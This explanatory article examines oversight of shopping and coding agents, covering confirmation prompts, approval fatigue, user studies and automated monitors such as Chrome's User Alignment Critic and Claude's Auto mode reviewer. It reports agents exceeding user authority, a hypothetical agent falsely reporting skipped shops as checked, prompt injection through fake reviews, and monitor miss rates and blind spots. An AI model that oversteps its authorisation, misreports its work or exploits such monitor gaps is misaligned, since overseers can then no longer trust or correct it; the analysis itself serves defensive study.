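In a test reported in Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), a checkout attempt took 10.3 seconds with the tools and 27.4 seconds with ordinary browser automation. The tools succeeded in all 60 attempts and browser automation in 56. The difference in reliability is less certain than the difference in speed, because if both methods were equally reliable, all four failures would still fall on the same method about 12% of the time. At ten seconds per checkout, a user has little chance of noticing a wrong address while the agent works,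 so the confirmation request needs to show the address.

### How often ChatGPT agent asked

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent includes tests of whether the agent asked when it should have. The main measure is confirmation recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant actions before which the agent asked}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, about the same as the two versions of Operator, at 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because its test wrongly counted many correct cases as failures. In separate tests of the most serious actions, the agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (on a shared document, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

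That model's recall figures for serious actions are reassuring, but recall doesn't account for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. A fuller test would also measure precision, the share of the agent's questions that concerned an action worth asking about.

Recall also doesn't measure whether the agent's question was accurate or whether a person would have read it. For instance, Operator's question about the survey in a malicious email would count as a success, even though it wrongly described the survey as requested by the user.

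OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks where it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all of them. But eight is a small sample, and an agent that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all eight about one time in ten.

### Forty requests or two

Suppose a price comparison takes 40 actions and one of them is a serious mistake, such as ordering the refurbished phone. The user could approve every action, or only two, such as filling the basket and placing the order. The chance of catching the mistake is

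$$P(\text{catch}) = q \times r$$

where $q$ is the chance that the agent asks before the bad action and $r$ is the chance that the user reads that request. Assume that anyone who reads it spots the mistake. If the agent asks before every action, $q$ is 100%. If it has to choose when to ask, OpenAI's 91% is a reasonable figure for illustration.

| | Approve all 40 actions | Approve two |
|---|---|---|
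| Catches the mistake if the user reads 90% of requests in both cases | 90% | 82% |
| Catches the mistake if the user reads 20% of the forty, or 90% of the two | 20% | 82% |
| Time to read every request, at five seconds each | 3 min 20 s | 10 s |

If users are equally attentive however many requests they get, asking for approval of every action is safer. The case for fewer requests therefore depends on people reading them more carefully, though the difference doesn't have to be large. If a user reads 90% of the requests when there are two, asking for approval of all 40 actions is worse if the user reads fewer than 82% of those requests. Even someone who reads each request 90% of the time would skip four of the 40 on average, and would read all of them in only 1.5% of tasks.

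This calculation slightly underestimates the benefit of frequent requests, because the word "renewed" might appear in several of them. If it appeared in four and the user had a 20% chance of reading each, they would see it at least once 59% of the time. That is still below 82%, and it assumes that the user decides afresh each time whether to read, which someone clicking out of habit probably doesn't do.

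For some products, the number of requests will fall in between. A user of Claude in Chrome's Manual mode can allow all actions on each shop's site, which could reduce 40 requests to about four. But those four requests would come when the agent first acts on each site, before the user knows which phone it will choose.

### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for programmers who repeatedly click "approve" as Claude Code runs commands and edits files. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* took this as evidence that human approval wasn't working as a safeguard. By August 2026, Anthropic's figure was 97%.

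A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The rate could also have risen because newer models propose fewer bad commands.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. (Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.)

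Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making Auto the default, so it had an interest in manual review doing badly. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than usual, though they knew someone was evaluating them. And most people can understand "€689 to shop A" more easily than a command that deletes files. For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often shoppers would catch a wrong payment. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply to shoppers too, since it doesn't depend on the requests being technical.

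People also respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off, so a product that asks about everything may end up not asking some users at all. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

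The usual reply is that people would read the requests if there were fewer of them and they came at better moments. Some of Anthropic's data support this. Users rejected only 3% of requests about individual actions but 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses Auto for all his coding but goes back to reviewing each item when Claude's work affects other teams. Such selective review is consistent with the reply, though it is only one person's habit.

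A plan gives the user more to disagree with, however, and many of those rejections may have been changes of mind about the design of a program rather than responses to danger. Anthropic's experiment didn't include dangerous plans, so it didn't measure how often people would notice them.

The 17% figure is a bigger problem for the reply. Testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen relatively few requests. If shoppers did no better, they would catch about 15% of mistakes with two requests that had a 91% chance of appearing before the bad action. That is more than 5%, but still too few to offer much protection.

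Even the early requests may not test the idea properly, because the testers may already have expected many more or brought habits from other software. Someone who receives two payment requests a month may read them much more carefully. A more direct test would be to send shoppers occasional payment requests and put the wrong seller or total in one of them. The evidence so far supports removing needless requests more strongly than it supports relying on the remaining ones.

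### What a payment request should state

Since the user may give a payment request only a few seconds, it should put the facts that could change their mind where they can't miss them. For the phone, it might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Seller | Shop A, at shop-a.example |
| Item | One Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus, 256 GB, new |
| Total | €689.00, including tax and delivery |
| Later charges | None |
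| Payment and delivery | Visa card ending in 4417; 12 Station Road |
| Cancellation and returns | Cancel free until it ships; return within 30 days, buyer pays postage |
| Compared with | Shop C, €693.90; shop D, €699.00; shop B has only a refurbished phone |

The seller's web address matters because a shop's name is easy to imitate, and on a marketplace the seller may be a different company from the site's owner. The item line should include the phone's condition, since "Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus, 256 GB" would also accurately describe the refurbished one.

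The total has to include delivery, or shop C's €679 would look like the best price. Even then, the total can mislead if the order includes a subscription. Suppose a shop adds a phone protection plan that is free for the first month and then costs €7.99 a month. The total on the day would correctly be €689.00, but over two years the customer would pay another €183.77. OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of what users should review before buying don't mention recurring charges, so the request for approval may not list them.

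The comparison line is less common, but it would help the user catch a mistake that the other details can't show. If the agent never got past the cookie banner at one shop, its request to buy from another would look normal. A line reading "Shop A: could not open" would give the user a reason to check that shop themselves.

If the agent's model fills in these lines, an error or a prompt injection that affected the purchase can affect the description too. A program could instead copy the seller, total and address from the checkout data, such as the structured record that Shopify's tools return. The shop still writes the product title and the terms, so this doesn't protect against a dishonest shop. The program could also cancel the order if the seller or item changes after approval, as Google's agent does when the price rises. An exact request may also be useful later if someone disputes a purchase.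 Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's payment protocol creates records that can show what information each party received.

The cancellation and return terms are probably the hardest part of a purchase request to get right, because they vary so much. Amazon allows 24 hours to cancel an Auto-Buy order, while Google sends "Buy for me" customers to the merchant for cancellations, returns and wrong items. An agent can look up the terms. Shopify, for example, offers a function that answers questions about a store's return policy. If the agent can't find the terms, it should tell the user in the request to treat the sale as final.

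## What people notice when they watch an agent or read its steps

A payment request can show the seller, the item and the total, but the user can't tell from it whether the agent compared the right prices. To check, they can watch the agent work or read its trace afterwards. In studies of both, people missed many of the agent's mistakes, even when finding them was their only job.

### The live browser, the steps, the screenshots and the summary

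*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that offers most of the views a supervisor might want. A text panel shows the user's request, the agent's plan, a line for each action, and a summary of each group of actions. A second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action brings up the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, it adds a final answer with a summary of how it got there. Commercial products offer similar views in different combinations. For example, ChatGPT agent showed users its reasoning and a list of its actions, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

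In the phone comparison, each view would help with different mistakes. A user watching the live browser could see the word "renewed" on shop B's page, but only if they looked during the few seconds the page was open. Screenshots remain available afterwards, but there may be dozens, and Magentic-UI sometimes captured a page before it had loaded. The list of steps is quicker to search, but it repeats any price the model has misread. The final summary is the quickest to read and leaves out the most.

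### Watch mode

OpenAI built watch mode into several products to make sure that someone was watching the agent. On certain sensitive sites, the agent paused unless the user was present. Operator did this with email, and Atlas did it with sites such as those of financial institutions, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. As long as the user stays, the agent continues without asking for approval. This avoids the approval fatigue described in the previous section, but gives the user nothing in particular to check. A browser can also detect whether a tab is in front much more easily than whether anyone is reading it.

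OpenAI doesn't appear to have kept watch mode in its current products. ChatGPT agent also had it, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users to ChatGPT Work, and OpenAI has closed Atlas. OpenAI's cloud browser relies on the site permissions and confirmations described earlier.

According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, it explains what it will send, where and why. It then asks the user to confirm immediately before sending, even if they have already approved the website or the task.

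A likely reason for dropping watch mode is that it fits badly with a cloud browser, which people use largely so that a task can continue after they close their laptop. The newer confirmations should work just as well for someone who has been away, but between confirmations the agent may now be working on a sensitive site with nobody watching.

### Pizza, tuna and aquarium passes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each, all of them employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and two young children and planned four visits in a year.

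The pizza task went well in eight of nine attempts. In the ninth, the participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser's cart held only two. Five of the ten attempts at the recipe task failed, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already on the screen.

Ten of the twelve attempts at the aquarium calculation were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents could get different prices. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

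The ten failures out of twelve are failures of the person and the agent together. Three out of six is closer to the rate at which people overlook errors, though the sample is tiny. People also let some problems go deliberately. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was probably good enough, which seems reasonable for a list of appetizers.

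Of the three tasks, the aquarium task is the most like comparing phone prices. If shop C didn't show its delivery charge until checkout, an agent could fill in a typical €5, and the total would look as precise as the others. To catch the guess, the user would have to notice that the €5 never appeared on any page.

### Three other ways to show the steps

Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written account with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer rather than the order of events. It put a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, then listed the assumptions the agent had made. For the phone, "new" and "256 GB" would be requirements, and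 "no members' discount" might be an assumption.

The participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. When an answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. Participants took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification and about six and a half with each of the other displays. But each display had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart may have had harder ones.

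Half of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This is a form of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. An agent comparing prices can follow a reasonable process, such as searching four shops, opening the product pages and choosing the lowest price, and still misread a price along the way. A flowchart makes it easy to follow those steps without noticing the error.

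Participants still wanted to see the process. Some felt lost with the specification and went back to the full trace to understand what the agent had done. When asked which display would best help them check an answer, participants on average ranked the original Magentic-UI trace first, although they liked using it least.

### Faster, no more accurate and more confident

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this design and half with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

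| | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when the person missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of how much the individual results vary. For two separate groups of judgements, it is

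$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right) \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average for each design, $s$ is the standard deviation pooled across both, and $df$ is the number of judgements minus two. The factor in brackets corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For the time taken to find an error, the difference is −41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

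The interval for time includes zero, so the new design may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. With about 13 judgements in each group, a study is likely to detect a difference only if it exceeds one standard deviation. The calculation for these two rows also treats the judgements as independent, although each person made several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals suggest. Samples this small can show that people make a certain kind of mistake, such as believing a cart holds three items when it holds two, but they can't show how often it happens or rule out that a better display would help.

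The averages in the paper imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new design. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. In this sample, people found no more errors with the new design, and those who missed an error felt surer that the answer was right.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a green tick. If an agent gave up on shop A because of a cookie banner but recorded all four shops as checked, the user would see a tick beside the requirement it had failed to meet. A separate program could check the requirements, but the user would then depend on that program's accuracy.

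Participants often checked the parts that were easiest to check. Nine of the 12 verified things like the arithmetic, and some of them then missed an error elsewhere. For example, checking that the price and delivery charge were added correctly wouldn't reveal that the price was for the wrong phone.

It is hard to say whether people at home would do better or worse than the participants. Many participants redid the task in their browser, which few people would do every day because it defeats the purpose of having an agent. But the researchers chose tasks that could not be checked from a single screenshot, and many ordinary tasks are easier. A user who knows they want a new phone, for example, might notice the word "renewed" at once.

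### Dark patterns

The websites in these studies weren't trying to mislead anyone, but some shops do, using manipulative page designs known as dark patterns. For example, shop A's checkout might include a pre-ticked box for screen insurance at €4.99 a month, with the price in small gray type and a large green button to continue. The design works if the agent or the person clicks the button without unticking the box.

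Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites modeled on popular shopping, social media and video sites, each with a single dark pattern. They first tested six agents working on their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running in the Browser Use software, each fell for six of the 16 patterns. Anthropic's own computer-use agent fell for two. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

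The agents often avoided a design without recognizing it. GPT-4o, for instance, ignored an emotional sales pitch because it took the first reasonably priced item, which would be a poor way to find the cheapest phone. In other cases, an agent noticed the problem but did nothing about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a duplicate item in its cart and went to the checkout anyway. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked. A user could have caught these mistakes by reading the agents' reasoning, which mentioned both the duplicate item and the ticked box.

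Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause the video, let it play if they approved of what the agent was doing, or skip the rest if they disagreed. The table shows how often people avoided the manipulation in seven of the 16 designs.

| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
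|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| False time limit | 100% | 100% |

Across all 16 designs, the average success rate was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising. In Tang and colleagues' figures, the rate was higher with supervision for ten designs, the same for four where everyone had already succeeded, and lower for two, although they write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the fall from 40% to 25% for registration could easily be chance.

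Operator's own results make supervision look less impressive. Nearly all of the failures under supervision came from the five designs on which Operator, in the earlier test, had stopped to ask. The agent had left the decision to a person, who often let the manipulation through. The recording may have made this more likely, because a real confirmation waits for an answer but a video continues unless someone stops it, so participants who did nothing in effect approved the action. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas a real customer still needs the phone, so people may supervise less cautiously in real life.

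Even the people who supervised the agent well often hadn't noticed any manipulation. Many stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This habit is useful because a user can be suspicious of a skipped page without knowing the name of a trick.

### What supervision did to people's attention

Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. When asked, participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of tasks when they supervised the agent and 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realized they might be too small.

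In the phone comparison, someone who watches the agent choose shop A may never look at the other listings on the page. That person is well placed to notice if the agent clicks the wrong button, but could easily miss a better offer two rows down.

The layout of the screen made supervision harder. The agent's written plan was in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and often missed what the agent did. Thirteen had to guess the reasons for its choices. One assumed that the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest, though someone supervising a price comparison should check this. Tang and colleagues recommend putting the explanations on the page itself, for example by highlighting the parts the agent has read. This should reduce the switching, but the highlights might also draw people's attention even further away from everything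 else.

The agents in this study are from early 2025, and newer models may well be better at unticking boxes. The findings about people's attention will probably stay true for longer, because they don't depend on how good the agent is.

### How programmers supervise their agents

Programmers have more experience with agents than most people do, and researchers have studied how programmers use them more closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They put their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the code afterwards. The researchers think this was partly because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished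 quickly.

To save time when reviewing, the developers relied on four shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Most of these shortcuts have an equivalent in shopping. A user who approved the plan "search shops A to D" may assume the agent searched all four. A user who skims would notice a tablet in the basket instead of a phone, but not a phone with the wrong amount of storage. Shoppers may trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects even more often than programmers do, since people are likely to want help with products they know little about. Relying on tests has the weakest equivalent, because a price comparison doesn't normally come with any.

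One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This is better than asking one agent twice, because different models may make different mistakes. But two agents that compare product pages would both miss a delivery charge that appears only at the checkout.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people review an agent's work. They gave each of 36 programmers six short tasks and a coding agent to do them with. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a set of automatic checks, and sometimes had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but was still wrong. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

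The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one further check of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks couldn't have revealed the defect.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. In 35 of the 71 cases, programmers found evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and still missed the problem.

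The success rate from this study doesn't transfer to web tasks. It ranged from 8% to 75% across the programming tasks, so it depended heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Reading someone else's code also takes training, while almost anyone can read a price. But a shopper, like the programmers, has to think of what might be wrong, find evidence that would show it, and interpret that evidence correctly. Asking the agent "Are you sure this is the cheapest?" is like asking it to check its own code, while opening shop C's checkout to see whether the total includes delivery is like testing the refund.

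Programmers resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. More of their checks addressed the right problem in the second half, though they didn't check more often. A shopper may never get such feedback. If the agent picks a phone that costs €20 more than necessary, the phone still works, and nobody tells the buyer that they overpaid.

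A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when they had done one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly people become less careful. If the effect is real, people will check agents less closely as the agents improve. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, the remaining errors were mostly misread values, which also give no visible sign that something went wrong.

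### Google's advice to monitor the agent

Google calls monitoring the most important protection for users of auto browse and says its safeguards aren't intended to replace monitoring. It recommends extra care with important tasks, sites that hold financial, legal or medical information, and anything where a mistake could be a problem. Google says possible mistakes include adding the wrong quantity to a cart and reporting that a task is done when it isn't.

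There is a good case for this advice. Supervision raised people's success against dark patterns from 72% to 85% on average, and everyone supervising dealt with the extra item in the cart. The user also has information that no safeguard can have, such as whether the family at the aquarium lives in Washington. Without it, an automatic check has no basis for flagging a nonresident ticket. A person who is watching can also stop the agent or take over before it places an order, which is better than finding the mistake in the stored record afterwards.

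The case against is that most people won't monitor the agent and those who do will miss a lot. In the third Magentic-UI study, people had a few minutes per answer, a clear instruction to judge it and nothing else to do, yet they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Eight of the 12 people in the first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, as most customers presumably do. Google lets subscribers to its most expensive plan request up to 200 tasks a day, which suggests it expects people to delegate a great deal. If each task took 165 seconds, the average for GPT-5.4 with a notepad in the WebMall tests, watching them all would take more than nine hours.

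None of these studies compared monitoring with other protections, so they don't show which is most important. But some protections, such as keeping the browser signed out of the user's bank, work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Google holds users responsible for what the agent does, but it would be unfair to expect them to be more vigilant than the trained programmers and employees of a technology company were in these tests.

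Watching an agent helps with some mistakes more than others. If the user's bank opens in the middle of a phone comparison, anyone watching will see that something is wrong and can still stop the agent. A misread price is much harder to notice. To catch one, the user would do better to check outside the trace, by opening the recommended phone at shop A and the runner-up at shop C and going as far as the total with delivery. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly advised users of its cloud browser to review the result and its source before relying on it. For a phone, this check takes a minute or two and would reveal a refurbished model, a missing delivery charge or a wrong digit, but not a cheaper offer that the agent never opened.

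## Automated checks on each action

Agents often act faster than people can read, and when the browser runs remotely, there may be nobody watching. Providers therefore add monitors, programs that check what an agent reads or does and can intervene.

A monitor can check the fiftieth action as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers caught fewer of them as the session went on, but the automated reviewer's results stayed about the same. Providers can also update a monitor without retraining the agent. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent several monitors and filters that the company could change quickly when it learned of a new attack.

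The extra checking makes Claude's Auto mode use more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes do. Every monitor also sometimes stops an action it should have allowed.

### What monitors check and how they respond

Monitors differ mainly in what information they receive. In the phone comparison, each kind would help with different problems.

| What the monitor checks | What it could catch | What it has trouble judging |
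|---|---|---|
| Page content | A fake review containing instructions for agents | Whether the agent clicked the right product |
| The proposed action | An attempt to open the user's bank | Whether the agent read the price correctly |
| The agent's reasoning | A plan to open an account to see the members' discount | A mistake the agent hasn't noticed |
| The whole trajectory | A shop that the agent skipped | A harmful first step, if it waits for the rest |

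Reasoning looks like the most informative of these, because it can reveal what the agent intends before it acts. But it isn't a complete record of why a model does something. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a monitor relying on the model's reasoning would have missed one serious incident in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has also said that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

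Monitors also differ in what they do when they find a problem. They can block the action and let the agent try something else, ask the user, alert someone at the company, or end the task. When a model tries to break out of one of Anthropic's own test environments, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That makes sense in a laboratory, where losing a test run does little harm and staff can investigate, but a shopper would soon stop using an agent that ended the task at every suspicious page.

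A monitor with a narrow task can be stricter. The business version of Chrome checks in real time whether sensitive data, such as financial records, is about to go somewhere the employer forbids. Berschadski writes that Chrome applies these checks to agents as well as employees.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that reviews each action Chrome's agent proposes, such as putting the phone it found at shop A in the basket.

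1. The planner proposes to click "Add to basket".
2. The critic receives a description of the action (its metadata) and the user's goal, but not the page itself.
3. It decides whether the action serves the goal.
4. If it approves, Chrome clicks the button. If it vetoes the action, Chrome doesn't click, and the critic sends feedback to the planner, which tries a different plan.
5. If the planner keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

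The critic never sees the page, which protects it from prompt injection. If both models read the fake review at shop D, the same sentence could mislead both. Because only the planner reads it, the critic can still veto an action that the review prompted. The design draws partly on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project on protecting agents from prompt injection. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions.

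The critic can't check facts that appear only on the page. It can't check whether €689 is the lowest price, whether the agent misread a digit, or whether "renewed" appears halfway down the listing. Adding a Galaxy S24 Plus to the basket at shop B looks like a sensible step toward the user's goal, so the critic would probably approve it. The critic also reviews actions one at a time, so it has nothing to veto when the agent skips a shop.

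The critic is therefore much better suited to catching a hijacked agent than a careless one. It may flag little in a price comparison that ends in a recommendation, because searching four shops and reporting a number involves no action that conflicts with the request.

In August 2026, Berschadski listed the critic among auto browse's protections and wrote that it vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly". Neither he nor Parker says how many harmful actions it misses or how many harmless ones it vetoes. Google presumably has such figures, because it runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and uses the success rate to judge each change to its defenses. It also offers up to $20,000 to outside researchers who demonstrate a serious breach.

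### Classifiers that look for prompt injection

Chrome also has a classifier that, unlike the critic, examines the pages the agent reads. It checks every page for prompt injection, which is text meant to manipulate the agent. It runs while the planner works out its next step, so it should add little delay. If it finds an attack, Chrome prevents the agent from acting on that content. Separate tools in Chrome look for ordinary scams aimed at people.

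The classifier can protect a price comparison when the critic can't. If the fake review tells agents to report shop D as the cheapest, an agent can comply without making a suspicious click, but the classifier can still find the instruction on the page. However, Parker describes the classifier as blocking actions and doesn't say whether it would also stop the agent from repeating the false claim to the user.

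Attacks can be hard to recognize because ordinary shop pages are full of instructions too. Parker says the classifier can't flag everything that might maliciously influence the model, and presents it as one of several layers of defense.

Claude Code has a similar check with a milder effect. It scans web pages, files and other material before the model reads them. If something looks like an attack, the check adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and return to what the user asked for. A mistaken warning does little harm, because the agent can still read the page and continue. But a correct warning helps only if the model follows it, whereas Chrome's block doesn't depend on the planner's response.

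### The reviewer in Claude's Auto mode

Auto mode combines that scan with a reviewer for the agent's actions. In the Chrome extension, the reviewer checks for problems such as data leaks and signs of prompt injection. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving each step. Claude Code does the same after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but Anthropic doesn't give the threshold for the extension.

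Anthropic has published more about how the reviewer works in Claude Code. Fixed rules first let through actions that can't change anything, such as searching a file. The reviewer, a Claude model, then makes a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block an action, it considers the same information again, but reasons through it before deciding.

That information consists of the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the content of pages and files to protect the reviewer from prompt injection, much as Google does with the critic. It also removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and page content, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that had overstepped their instructions. Of the combinations Anthropic tried, the reviewer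 missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The user's wording therefore matters a good deal. If someone writes "Compare the prices of these phones" and the agent tries to place an order, the reviewer can see the conflict. "Get me the cheapest one" is harder to judge because it is unclear whether the user has given permission to pay. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action.

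Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because that last figure rests on only 52 examples, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

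In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had let through. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0%, with the automated reviewer alone, to 89.6%. A shopper would probably add more, since shoppers have information that the reviewer lacks, such as which phone they want.

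BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with much worse results. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied in how clearly the user stated the task, how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes largely from the choice of cases. Anthropic's examples were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they may have been relatively blatant. The stress test was designed to include vague requests, where even people might disagree about what the user had permitted. All these figures come from Claude Code, and a reviewer may do better or worse with online shopping than with programmers' commands.

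The fallback to manual approval should rarely happen by chance. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, any three in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. In practice, an agent often retries something similar, and the reviewer may repeat its mistake. Either way, the agent is stuck and a person should look. But that person then gets a request at every step, which brings back the approval fatigue that Auto mode was supposed to avoid, and someone who left the agent running overnight won't be there to answer. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the process instead of asking for approval.

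### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). In 10,000 actions, it will raise an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones, or roughly 105 false alarms for each real one.

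The chance that an alarm is correct follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With the figures above, a flagged action has a 0.94% chance of being harmful. That is about 94 times the chance for an average action, but harmful actions are so rare that the flagged action is still almost certainly harmless.

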